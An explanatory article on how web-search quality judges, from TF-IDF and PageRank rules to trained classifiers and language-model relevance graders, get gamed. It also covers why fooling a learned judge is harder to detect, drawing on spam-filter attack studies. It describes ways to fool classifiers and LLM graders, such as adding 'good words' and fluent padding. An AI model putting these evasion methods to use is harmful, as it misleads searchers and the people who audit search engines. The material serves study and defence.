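# How learned quality judges in web search are gamed, and why the gaming is harder to detect than rule-based spam

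## How search engines score pages, and what counts as gaming the score

A web search engine collects and stores pages and, when someone types a query, returns an ordered list of the pages it scores highest. Most people look only at the first few results, so a high position brings more visitors and more income from advertising and sales. This gives publishers a reason to raise a page's score whether or not the page improves. Gaming the score means raising it without a matching gain in the page's usefulness to readers. Older research mostly calls this web spam or search engine spam.

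Early search engines scored pages largely with rule-based signals, which are formulas that people wrote and can read, based on measures such as how often a word appears on a page or how many links point to it. Search engines now also use learned judges, which are models trained on examples to score a page, site or link for quality or relevance. When somebody games a written formula, an engineer can read it to see what went wrong, but a trained model has no such readable formula. Researchers disagree about whether that makes gaming harder to do or only harder to notice.

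*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) is the main historical source for the rule-based period. It surveys about 250 publications on the contest between search engines and the people who try to deceive them.

### From the crawl to the results page

Google describes its search engine as having three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. It warns site owners that not every page gets through all of them. A search engine can apply a quality score at each stage.

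The crawler is a program that follows links and downloads what it finds. It cannot download everything, so the engine has to decide which page in the queue comes next, before it has that page's text. In *Document Quality Scoring for Web Crawling*, Pezzuti, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that a page's quality score correlates with the scores of the pages it links to, so the score of a downloaded page can serve as an estimate for its neighbours. They also simulated a crawl that began from 100,000 random pages and reached 29 million. A crawler that fetched high-scoring pages first made relevant pages available to searchers sooner than crawlers that followed links in a fixed order. However, the simulated crawler could score each page's text before downloading it, while a real one would have only the estimate from neighbouring pages. Scoring need not slow a crawl down, because, as *Neural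 Prioritisation for Web Crawling* (2025) points out, an engine can do it during the pauses that crawlers often leave between requests to the same site.

The index is the engine's stored copy of the web. An engine can use a quality score to leave poor pages out of the index, or to sort pages into tiers by quality and search the top tier first. Google lists low-quality content as a common reason for not indexing a page. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reviewed the September 2025 ruling in the US antitrust case over Google's search business and reported that the index holds a spam score for each page, and that spam, quality and popularity signals all affect what Google crawls. The site added that some of these statements came from people outside Google and may not describe how the engine works today.

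When a query arrives, the engine first retrieves candidate pages, often by matching words, which takes little computation, and then ranks them with methods that take more. Castillo and Davison distinguish static ranking factors, which an engine computes in advance because they do not depend on the query, from dynamic ones, which it can compute only once it has the query. A general quality score is static, while the output of a neural ranker, a neural network that scores how well a page answers a particular query, is dynamic.

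Learned judges have been added to the older ranking rules, and a page's position depends on both. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes Google's top-level signals as aggregates of many "raw" ones. Google's public guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank, a link formula from the 1990s, as still part of the core, alongside language-understanding models such as BERT. According to the guide, ranking works mainly at the level of individual pages, but classifiers for whole sites also contribute.

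Spam filtering runs alongside the other stages. Castillo and Davison describe filters that work during crawling, during indexing, and after a first ranking, when a filter can look for results whose statistics differ sharply from those of the other results for the same query. Google's current system, SpamBrain, is learned, and human reviewers handle some of what it misses. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* says the company's systems find 40 billion spammy pages a day, compared with 25 billion in an older post, *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*.

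### One page and three judges

A hypothetical 300-word page explains how to remove limescale from a kettle. The first half is a memory of the author's grandmother's kitchen, and the second gives the method, with quantities and a soaking time. The word "kettle" appears six times and "descale" three times. Somebody searches for "descale kettle".

A classic written rule scores the page by TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Term frequency is the share of the page's words that a given word makes up. Inverse document frequency is the logarithm of the number of pages in the collection divided by the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, write the score as a sum over the words of the query:

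score(query, page) = Σ TF(word) × IDF(word)

Suppose the collection has a million pages, of which 1,000 contain "kettle" and 100 contain "descale". With natural logarithms, the two IDF values are about 6.9 and 9.2. The term frequencies are 6/300 and 3/300, so the page scores 0.02 × 6.9 + 0.01 × 9.2, or about 0.23. Because the rule computes the score from word counts and a query, anyone can check it by hand and see how to raise it. If the page's owner pastes the phrase "descale kettle" at the bottom twenty times, the score rises to about 1.15, five times the original, and the page becomes slightly worse to read.

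A quality classifier scores a page without a query. Pezzuti and colleagues used a small language model that takes a page's plain text and outputs the logarithm of the estimated probability that the page is relevant to at least one possible query. A probability of one half gives a score of about −0.69, and higher probabilities give scores closer to zero. The researchers adapted the model to their web collection using examples rather than written scoring rules. They treated 9.1 million pages with a relevance label as examples of quality and the remaining pages as examples of its absence, and training adjusted the model's weights until its scores separated the two groups. The labels came from a commercial search engine's click log, so "quality" here means resemblance to pages that people clicked on for some query, which is related to usefulness but not the same.

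Older classifiers were only partly readable, because engineers wrote the formula for each feature but a learning algorithm worked out from labelled examples how to combine them. There were hundreds of features for each page, such as its length, the number of words in its title and the number of links leaving it. Castillo and Davison describe the usual output as an estimated probability that a page is spam, called a "spamicity" score, with a threshold above which the engine acts.

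The third judge is a language-model grader, a general language model that receives its instructions in words. The best-documented design is UMBRELA, an open reproduction of a grader that Microsoft's Bing uses to assess relevance. *UMBRELA* (2024) takes its scale from the human assessors of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations run by a US government standards institute. The model receives a query and a passage and must return a whole number from 0 to 3. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reproduces the instructions. A 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means that it seems related but does not answer it. A 2 means that it contains some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in extraneous material, and a 3 means that it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The model must also consider what the searcher probably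 wanted and how trustworthy the passage is, then give the number without any reasoning.

On that scale the kettle page ought to get a 2. The answer is there, but behind the grandmother.

It is less certain whether a given model would return a 2. Farzi and Dietz compared models' grades with those of human assessors using Cohen's κ, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the most recent of their three test collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.31, DeepSeek V3 0.26 and the small FLAN-T5-large 0.06. These models are now old, so the figures are best treated as historical. When the researchers used the grades to rank whole search systems, even FLAN-T5-large produced nearly the same ranking as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.87, against 0.91 for GPT-4o). Mistakes on single passages largely cancel out over thousands of them, so a search company can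 still use such a grader to find out which of two ranking systems is better. The mistakes matter for gaming because a publisher promoting one page needs only one of them.

Search engines mostly use graders of this kind to label data for training and testing rankers, so a passage the graders overrate can affect search results indirectly, through what a ranker learns from it.

All three judges can score units other than single pages. Castillo and Davison report that people label spam by domain, host (roughly, one website), page or element within a page, and one of the earliest classifiers in their survey judged links. To judge a site, an engine can average features over its pages or take their maximum. Judging a larger unit provides more evidence but obscures differences within it, since a respectable site may have a comment section full of planted links.

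### The classic techniques, and the traces they left

The twenty phrases that the kettle page's owner pasted in are an example of keyword stuffing, which exploits term frequency, the only part of the TF-IDF formula that a page's author fully controls. The repetition is evidence of the stuffing. Castillo and Davison report a study by Ntoulas and colleagues that found abnormally many words in the titles of spam pages and more redundancy in their text. The researchers measured redundancy by compressing each page, since repetitive text shrinks more than ordinary prose. They also compared each page's three-word sequences with those of the whole collection and found that the sequences on spam pages were either far too improbable or far too probable.

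Hidden text is keyword stuffing that readers can't see, such as white words on a white background or words in a font too small to see. It worked because the engine counted every word in the page's file, whether or not the word was visible on the page. An engine can detect white-on-white text from the same file, because the text and background colours match. Castillo and Davison already called the approach old and generally useless, though Google's current spam policies still list it.

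Link farms followed once engines began to count links. PageRank treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves have many. Written for a single page i, in a web of N pages, it is

PR(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

where the sum runs over every page j that links to i, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and ε is a small constant, usually 0.1 or 0.15. The first term gives every page a little PageRank merely for existing. A spammer can therefore create thousands of worthless pages, collect that minimum from each, and point them all at one target. Castillo and Davison distinguish farms in which one owner poses as many from farms in which separate owners agree to link to each other.

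Search engines can look for link farms by their link structure and growth. Their pages link to one another far more densely than ordinary sites do, and large farms tend to appear quickly and then stop growing. Engines can also test how PageRank scores change with ε. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Castillo and Davison summarise, proved that a group of pages can multiply its combined PageRank by at most 1/ε through links among its own members, or about 6.7 times when ε = 0.15. Because this limit falls as ε rises, an engine can compute PageRank with several values of ε and look for high-scoring pages whose scores drop steeply at higher values.

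Cloaking means serving one page to the crawler and another to readers. It exploits the assumption that readers will see the same text the engine downloads, rather than exploiting a scoring formula. The server recognises the crawler by its network address or by the name it gives when it requests the page. Comparing the two copies can reveal cloaking, but a difference isn't proof, because honest pages also change between visits. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, Wu and Davison (2006) first compared one copy fetched as a crawler with one fetched as a browser, which cleared most pages after only two downloads. For the rest, they fetched a second pair to see whether the page changed between visits by the same kind of visitor, as a news page does, or differed only between crawler and browser, as a cloaked page does. In earlier work they had found some cloaking on about 9% of the pages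 in a set drawn from popular queries, but much of it was harmless, with servers leaving advertisements or session codes out of the crawler's copy. Of the pages their classifier flagged as deceptive, 93% were, and it caught 85% of all the deceptive pages.

Much of this spam was easy to spot because spammers had to mass-produce pages to make money. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that a spammer earned a few dollars per sale through Amazon or eBay and about six dollars per sale of Viagra. At those rates, and with few visitors buying anything, spamming was profitable only with millions of page views. Spammers therefore used programs to generate pages, and those pages shared templates. One group of researchers removed all the words from pages and compared only the formatting code. Pages with matching code probably came from the same source, whatever their text was about.

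### Where optimisation ends and gaming begins

Search engine optimisation is the practice of making pages rank higher in unpaid results. Search engines tolerate much of it, and Google even publishes a starter guide. Castillo and Davison call the boundary between optimisation and spam "fuzzy", and the kettle page shows why.

If the owner deletes the passage about the grandmother, readers reach the method sooner, and a grader following UMBRELA's instructions should now give the page a 3 instead of a 2. This edit helps readers even if the owner made it only to raise the score. Pasting in the twenty phrases also raised a score, but it helped nobody. Some edits fall between these two. For example, the owner might add a fluent, accurate section of questions and answers about kettles, in which every heading repeats something people search for. A few readers will find the section useful, but most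 will scroll past it.

People have defined gaming in several ways. Alan Perkins's 2001 taxonomy, which Castillo and Davison quote, counts a practice as legitimate if a publisher would do it even if search engines did not exist, or if a search engine permits it in writing. Taken strictly, the first criterion would rule out giving a page a plain title so that searchers can find it, and the second lets the search engine decide what is legitimate.

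Google's policies define violations by their purpose. Cloaking requires an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users, and link spam means links made primarily to manipulate rankings. Because purpose can't be observed directly, the policies rely on examples and exceptions. Text inside a folding panel does not count as hidden, a paywall is not cloaking if Google's crawler can access the same content as subscribers, and a paid link is acceptable if its code marks it as paid. The policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

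The older Google post defines spam as techniques that mimic the signals of quality without supplying the quality. Defining gaming by the lack of a gain to readers is similar, and it doesn't require knowing the publisher's intent. In 2006 Google temporarily removed the German sites of BMW and Ricoh from its index for using deceptive redirects, although their content was legitimate and good. Castillo and Davison take this as evidence that spam and quality are separate dimensions. The other approaches have trouble with this case, but under the definition based on gain to readers, the redirects were gaming because they didn't make BMW's useful pages any more useful.

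This definition is hard to apply in practice. Showing that a score rose without a gain to readers requires measuring that gain separately from the score, and search engines have no direct measure of it. Google told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that its signals, such as the text on a page or the links to it, are proxies for quality and are vulnerable to manipulation. Human judgement is the obvious substitute, but people disagree about which pages are spam. Castillo and Davison report agreement between labellers at κ values of 0.45 in one study and 0.56 in another. Many cases are clear, but a classifier trained on these labels also learns from the inconsistent labels given to unclear ones.

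### What a publisher can change, and what it can see

A publisher has complete control over its own text, and therefore over most static ranking factors, such as page length and the ratio of text to code. But Spirin and Han assume that no spammer can change a word's inverse document frequency, a measure of how rare the word is across the web, because the web is too large for one person's pages to affect it.

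Publishers only partly control the links to their pages. A publisher can freely link its own pages together, but this does little for their PageRank unless the rest of the web links to some of them. To get those outside links, it can buy them, post them in open comment sections and forums, break into other sites, or take over expired domain names that still carry their former owners' reputation. A publisher can also inflate its scores by adding pages in volume. New pages cost almost nothing, and generative AI has made fluent ones cheap too, which is why Google's policies now name generative AI under "scaled content abuse". New domain names still cost money, so scores attached to whole domains are more expensive to inflate.

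The publisher can observe much less. It can look up its page's rank for a query. Google's Search Console, a service for site owners, also reports whether a page is in the index and sends a notice when a human reviewer has imposed a penalty, but it does not show the page's spam score or the weights behind its rank. Google forbids automated queries for checking rankings, which limits how often a publisher can test unless it is willing to break the rules. Castillo and Davison conclude that spammers, not knowing which features count, do best to game every signal they believe an engine might use. They also note that researchers have run controlled experiments to find out which factors matter, using published methods that a spammer could repeat.

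Google deliberately keeps its scoring secret, a policy it traces to the 1999 paper in which its founders described PageRank, after which spammers began paying each other for links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* quotes an affidavit for Google's appeal in the US antitrust case, in which the company argued against giving competitors its spam scores because "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". A publisher who edits a page and sees it climb from ninth place to fourth can't tell from the ranking whether the page's total score across several hundred factors rose or five rivals slipped.

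## The case that learned judges are harder to game than rules

A written rule gives publishers a fixed target, and many rules are easy to satisfy. The owner of the kettle page, for example, raised its TF-IDF score by pasting in the same phrase repeatedly. People who expect learned judges to be harder to game argue that no trick this simple will work on a model that has learned from thousands of human opinions about pages.

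Part of the case for learned judges is that they weigh many features together. Pasting search phrases into a page raises its count of query words, but also makes the page repetitive and fills it with popular search terms. A model trained on labelled spam can learn that bad pages tend to have all of these features at once. To raise the score, the page's owner has to bring every feature closer to the values found on good pages. As the model uses more features, imitating a good page becomes more like writing one.

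They also argue that a learned judge is easier to fix than a set of rules after spammers get past it. An engineer who relies on rules has to work out what the spammers are doing and write a formula against it. With a learned judge, the engineer can collect pages that got through, label them and retrain the model.

### Filters for the spam of 2006 and 2009

In 2006 Castillo, Donato and colleagues, in *Know your Neighbors*, built what they believed was the first spam detector to combine the text of pages with the links between them. They used a crawl of British sites, with 77.9 million pages on about 11,400 hosts, and volunteers labelled a sample of the hosts as normal, borderline or spam. The researchers computed 236 features for each host, 140 from links and 96 from text. The text features included how well a page compressed and what share of its words came from popular queries. A learning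 algorithm built decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests on feature values, and the detector classified each host by a vote among the trees.

The results support combining features. One of the strongest single features compared a host's PageRank with its TrustRank, a variant of PageRank that spreads outward from a set of trusted sites. Used alone, it marked honest hosts as spam at a rate of about 25%. The trees with all the features caught 78.7% of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the honest ones. With only link features, they caught about as much spam but wrongly flagged 9.0% of honest hosts. With only text features, they wrongly flagged 3.7% but caught just 64.9% of the spam.

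The researchers then used the fact that spam hosts get most of their links from other spam hosts. They gave each host one more feature, the average predicted spam score of the hosts it was linked with, and retrained the trees. After two rounds the detector caught 88.4% of spam hosts and wrongly flagged 6.3% of honest ones. Spammers can rewrite their own text, but this feature depends partly on sites other people own.

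The detector was still far from safe to use for automatic penalties. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about one in three of the hosts it flagged was honest, because honest hosts greatly outnumber spam. The text features also did worse than in the earlier study by Ntoulas and colleagues, with an F-measure of 0.683 compared with 0.877. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged hosts that are spam. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the spam text in their collection was much more like honest text than the spam in the earlier study.

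Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2011), in *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets*, measured whether a filter improves search results rather than whether it recognises spam. They scored the 500 million English pages in ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion pages crawled in early 2009. Their very simple classifier noted which four-character sequences occurred in a page and added up a learned weight for each. It ignored links and how often each sequence occurred. An ordinary desktop computer scored all the pages in 48 hours.

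They trained it separately on three sets of pages and averaged the three scores. The first set was the British collection from 2006. For the second, they ran 1,000 popular queries, labelled the top ten results for each as spam without looking at them, and used 10,000 pages from a human-edited directory as the non-spam examples. The third set was 756 pages that one research group had judged by hand in two hours and twenty minutes.

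The researchers tested the combined filter on pages that a different group had judged. Given a random spam page and a random honest page, the filter rated the spam page as spammier about 95% of the time. They also applied it to the 37 sets of results that research groups had submitted for the full collection at TREC 2009. Removing the pages it ranked in the spammiest 70% of the collection raised the average number of relevant pages in the top ten from an estimated 2.5 to 4.2. All but one of the 37 sets improved, and the exception consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages. A simple word-matching system of the researchers' own had come last, with 0.8 relevant pages in the top ten. After filtering it had 4.4, more than the best system had without filtering. Some of the systems that improved had already used spam filters, including one that used Yahoo's spam labels.

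The study gives good support to the claim about retraining, since a little over two hours of labelling was enough to train a useful filter. When trained only on the examples from 2006, the filter was almost as accurate on pages crawled three years later. But the study did not test resistance to gaming, because the pages were older than the filter and nobody had written them to get past it. The spam was aimed at other rankers, so spammers had no reason to care which four-character sequences they used.

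### Panda and the content farms

Google's Panda update is an example of a learned approach to quality on a live search engine, where publishers could respond. It followed the failure of a rule that estimated a page's quality partly from how many other pages linked to it. According to notes of a call with Google engineer Pandu Nayak, which the US Department of Justice published as a court exhibit, advertisers exploited this signal by building content farms, large sites of useless content meant to attract searchers and show them ads. In the department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. He started Google's page quality team around that time.

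Google launched Panda in early 2011 to push such sites down. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) lists 23 questions of the kind its engineers asked themselves when writing algorithms to assess quality, including whether a reader would trust the article, whether they would give the site a credit card number, and whether the article could appear in a printed magazine. People can answer such questions easily, but nobody knows how to write a formula for them. Google itself called writing an algorithm to assess quality the much harder task.

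Google kept Panda's signals secret, like the rest of its scoring, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the algorithm followed the questions. Kim did not mention Panda, but his account of Google's signals in general gives some idea of the method. For most signals, he said, Google takes data such as page content, clicks and labels from human raters, and fits a regression, a formula whose numbers come from the data.

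Google also told publishers that poor pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site, and advised them to improve, merge, move or remove them. This made it riskier to publish thousands of cheap articles in the hope that a few would rank. Google's main advice was to concentrate on readers rather than on the ranking algorithm, which should be the best strategy if learned judges are hard to game.

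Softpedia (2011) reported that Panda affected some 12% of search results and also hit some smaller sites that were not content farms. The 12% figure shows how large the change was, but not whether readers got better results. Google's own reports from this period are mixed. In *Google ups webspam fight*, Brewster reported that, according to Google engineer Matt Cutts, English-language spam in the results was less than half its level five years earlier but had risen slightly in recent months. Google had responded with a redesigned classifier for single pages. Panda is therefore evidence that a search company facing a gamed rule turned to broader measures of quality, but much weaker evidence that publishers found those measures harder to game.

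### Language models as relevance assessors

A judge trained on human opinions can't be much better than those opinions, and good ones are expensive. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tested whether a language model could supply them. They had a version of GPT-4 label 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from a 2004 TREC collection, then compared its labels with those of the people who had written the queries.

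The researchers tried 32 versions of the instructions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. For comparison, they calculated a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an older study. Asking the model to rate the document's topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall grade helped most, raising κ by 0.21 on average. When the researchers paraphrased their best instructions in 42 ways, κ varied between 0.50 and 0.72, and they could see no reason why some paraphrases did better than others.

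Microsoft also tested the approach on Bing, using about 2.5 million pairs of results where real searchers had said which they preferred. The language model was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, while Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate. The model cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers. Since late 2022, Bing has used labels from language models and expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements. These measurements test the search engine but don't set the order of live results.

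GPT-4 is now old, and newer models do not necessarily agree with people this well. Farzi and Dietz found lower agreement for GPT-4o, though they used a different collection and different instructions. More importantly for gaming, Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4 on documents that nobody had written to deceive it. A grader can agree with people on ordinary documents and still overrate a passage that merely repeats the words of the query.

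### When honest work is the cheapest way to a higher score

These studies measure how well a judge sorts pages that already exist. Once publishers know that a judge is scoring their pages, they change them, but they will make them better only if that is the easiest way to raise the score. Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when a scoring rule decides something they care about. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) write in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that earlier work in computer science tended to treat every such response as undesirable. Their model allows some responses to be gaming and others to be real improvement.

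In their model, a person has a limited budget of effort to divide between several actions. The judge can't observe the actions, only the features they produce:

F_i = f_i(Σ α_ji × x_j)

Here x_j is the effort spent on action j, and α_ji is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function f_i increases with effort, but each extra unit may add less. The judge computes a score from the features, and the person divides their effort to get the highest score.

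Suppose a publisher has $100 to spend on a page, and the judge scores only the text. Spending the money on research would raise the score by 2 points, and spending it on rewording would raise it by 5, so the publisher rewords. Doubling every score would not change that choice, because rewording would still raise the score two and a half times as much.

The search engine could retrain the judge on pages with polished wording and nothing new in them, until a dollar of rewording added less than 0.02 to the score. Or it could score a second feature that research also improves, such as reputation based on links from other sites. Good research attracts some links, but the publisher can also buy them.

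| One dollar spent on | Adds to text score | Adds to reputation score | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Rewording | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Buying links | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The publisher now does research. Each trick still raises its own feature more than research does, but research raises both features at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. The owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but improving the restaurant increases both good reviews and check-ins.

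In this example, research is the publisher's best choice only if the reputation score counts for between 0.75 and 2 times as much as the text score. If reputation counts for less than that, the publisher goes back to rewording, and if it counts for more, the publisher buys links.

Sometimes no balance works. Suppose links become cheaper, so that a dollar's worth adds 0.08 to the reputation score. The publisher can now spend 40 cents on rewording and 50 cents on links and get the same two scores that a dollar of research would bring, with 10 cents left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when this is possible, the publisher will not choose research under any judge whose score never falls when a feature rises. Conversely, they proved that if faking the results of honest work costs at least as much as the work itself, the judge can encourage the work with a simple weighted sum of the features.

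This supports only half of the case for learned judges, because it shows why weighing several features together helps but not why a complicated model would be better than a simple one. If any judge of this kind can encourage honest work, so can a weighted sum that an engineer can read. Google's ranking has roughly this form. According to the notes of Nayak's call that the US Department of Justice published, its top-level signals are weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals, and engineers design each signal to push a page's ranking in one direction only. Training can still help a search engine find features that are easy to improve honestly and hard to fake. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer already knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, but a search engine has to estimate this from data.

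### What has to be true for the argument to hold

A learned judge is harder to game only if its weaknesses are hard to find. In the model, people know exactly how the judge scores them, but most publishers do not. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who don't fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another. They may be unable to tell which trick would benefit them most, especially if the judge is complicated or secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of secrecy as a defence, because people can learn about a judge by watching its decisions and because secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

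Exploiting a weakness also has to cost more than honest work, and these costs can change even if the judge doesn't. Suppose a writing tool halves the cost of rewording in the table's example, so that a dollar of rewording adds 0.10 to the text score. The publisher can then fake the results of a dollar of research with 20 cents of rewording and 80 cents of links. If rewording becomes any cheaper, no weighting of the two features will make research the better choice. The engine would need a new feature, or a judge that gives less credit for rewording.

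Finally, the search engine has to be able to repair the judge. Cormack and colleagues showed that a new filter can need little labelling. A language-model grader may be even easier to change, because engineers can rewrite its instructions and check the result against trusted labels. Thomas and colleagues tested paraphrases of their grader's instructions. In 989 of 1,000 trials, the paraphrase that did best on half of the documents beat the original instructions on the other half.

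Kim's account of Google supports the opposite view. He said that almost all of Google's signals, apart from the language-model systems RankBrain and DeepRank, were "hand-crafted" so that engineers would know what to fix if something broke. He said Microsoft's more complex machine-learning systems were hard to fix, and that deep learning had made the problem worse. He counted regressions on raters' labels as hand-crafted, so many of these signals are also learned judges, but simple enough for an engineer to understand. Google has also tried to break the output of one of its language-model rankers into more transparent components. Engineers can retrain a judge without understanding why it failed, but they need examples of the pages it misjudged, so someone has to notice those pages first.

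## The case that learned judges are gamed in ways that are harder to see

Sceptics of learned judges argue that the hard part is noticing which pages a judge overrates, because gamed and honest pages with high learned scores look much alike. They can accept that a learned judge is harder to fool than a written rule and still worry that nobody will find out when someone does fool it.

### Two pages and an auditor

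Suppose the first complaint a search engine's auditor looks into is about the kettle page with the twenty pasted phrases. The engine's written rule penalises any page on which a single word, other than common ones such as "the", makes up more than 5% of the text. The page now has 340 words, and 26 of them (7.6%) are "kettle", so the auditor can confirm the penalty by counting. The auditor can also tell the owner how to fix the page, since deleting ten of the phrases would leave 16 uses of "kettle" in 320 words, or exactly 5%, which the rule allows.

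The second complaint is about another site's kettle page. The engine uses a classifier to score page quality from 0 to 1 and admits pages that score at least 0.50 to the top tier of its index. This page used to score 0.48. Its owner added 120 words of general background and three subheadings, shortened some sentences, and linked to two well-known reference sites. The page now scores 0.53, though its instructions for removing limescale are no better. Its length, number of subheadings and links, and average sentence length are all normal for household advice.

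| | Stuffed page | Fluently edited page |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of words that are "kettle" | Classifier's score |
| Before and after | 2.0%, then 7.6% | 0.48, then 0.53 |
| Threshold | At most 5% | At least 0.50 |
| What the auditor needs | The page | The page and the same version of the model |
| What the auditor can recompute | The percentage, the size of the breach and its cause | The score |
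| What the auditor still has to find out | Nothing that affects the penalty | Whether the page deserves its score |

If the engine has kept the earlier copy of the second page, the auditor can undo one edit at a time and rerun the classifier. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score. The rise from 0.48 to 0.53 takes the log-odds from −0.08 to 0.12. Four edits that each add 0.05 would account for this rise. The page would still pass with any two of them undone, so the auditor cannot attribute the pass to any single edit. In a neural network, the effects may not simply add together, and an edit's apparent effect can depend on which others the auditor has already undone.

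### The argument in five steps

1. Breaking a written rule is itself the evidence. Once the auditor has counted 7.6%, there is nothing left to prove. A score of 0.53 breaks no rule, because good pages are supposed to score well. Showing that the page is poor doesn't prove gaming either. If the scores are accurate probabilities that a page is good, 47 of every 100 pages that score 0.53 are poor even when nobody games anything.

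2. Many different edits lead to the same score. If the owner of the second page had 40 small edits to choose from, each worth 0.05, there would be 91,390 ways to pick the four that take the score to 0.53. People who stuff keywords all have to repeat words, so a detector can look for repetition. People who game a learned judge may have no edit in common.

3. The features that raise the score are also the marks of good pages. Subheadings and reference links raise it because good pages in the training data tended to have them. If the engine began to penalise them, it would produce false positives, meaning honest pages marked as spam.

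4. Nobody has a list of the judge's errors, and that includes the engine. An engineer who reads the TF-IDF formula can predict that publishers will repeat words. With a large trained model, engineers mostly have to discover errors by trying pages on it. Retraining then removes some errors and may add others, so what the engineers learned about the old version may not apply to the new one.

5. A checker built like the judge may share its errors. No company can pay people to read every page, so the obvious checker is another model. But if both models learned from similar examples, the edits that fooled the judge may fool the checker as well, and their agreement tells the auditor little.

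The first step is true of limits and penalties, but many written formulas give rewards. The stuffed page raised its TF-IDF score fivefold without breaking any rule, and the engine needed a separate rule to penalise the repetition. Because the formula was written down, engineers at least could see which rule to add.

### Good words and spam filters

Research on email spam tested parts of this argument two decades ago. Mail providers were already using trained filters, and spammers were already rewriting messages to get past them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer, and named web search as a field with a similar arms race. Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam, which adds up the evidence from each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word:

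log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | honest)]

A word that is more common in honest mail than in spam lowers a message's total score, and the filter blocks the message if that score is above a threshold. In the model, the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would bring a message below the threshold, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth more than they cost.

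The researchers tried this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages. The filter initially missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. The researchers then built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account. Against added words, it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no honest ones. However, they built this filter knowing the spammer's strategy and costs, while the spammer assumed the filter was an ordinary one.

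When the researchers repeated the game for several rounds, it never reached a stable outcome. The spammer added words typical of honest mail, and once the filter had relearned from those messages, the words no longer counted as signs of honesty. The spammer then dropped them, the filter relearned again, and they counted as signs of honesty once more. The aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, so retraining was worthwhile, but it kept changing which errors the filter made.

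Real spammers don't know exactly how a filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that they do, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about some simple classifiers to get past them. Their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how many honest-looking words a spammer would have to add to get a message through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which chooses its weights to get the labels right instead of modelling how often each word occurs in each kind of mail. With both filters set to block 10% of honest mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

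An attacker who could not test messages on the filters could compare public collections of English text with an archive of spam, and choose words common in the first and rare in the second. Adding about 112 such words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and about 149 would get half past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send a few thousand test messages needed only 59 words for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy. With more than 60,000 test messages, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

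The more accurate filter was therefore easier to fool for an attacker who could test it, and its error rate on ordinary mail did not reveal this. Lowd and Meek found the reason by looking at the weights, some of which were so large that a few words could outweigh the rest of a message. They could inspect the weights this way because both filters gave each feature a single weight. A neural network does not, so this kind of weakness is harder to find before somebody exploits it.

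The study also suggests that checking one model with another built by a different method would have made the attacker's job harder but not impossible. The two filters had learned from the same messages by different methods. Words chosen from news articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, where the attacker needed an estimated 735 of them. But words chosen from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, worked against both filters. The attacker needed an estimated 257 of these for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

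A filter might look for strings of unrelated words at the end of a message. Lowd and Meek pointed out that an attacker could evade this by finding ordinary paragraphs that contained the right words, or by using a language model to write sentences with them. They did not test either method. Language models in 2005 wrote poor prose, but publishers can now produce fluent text of this kind cheaply.

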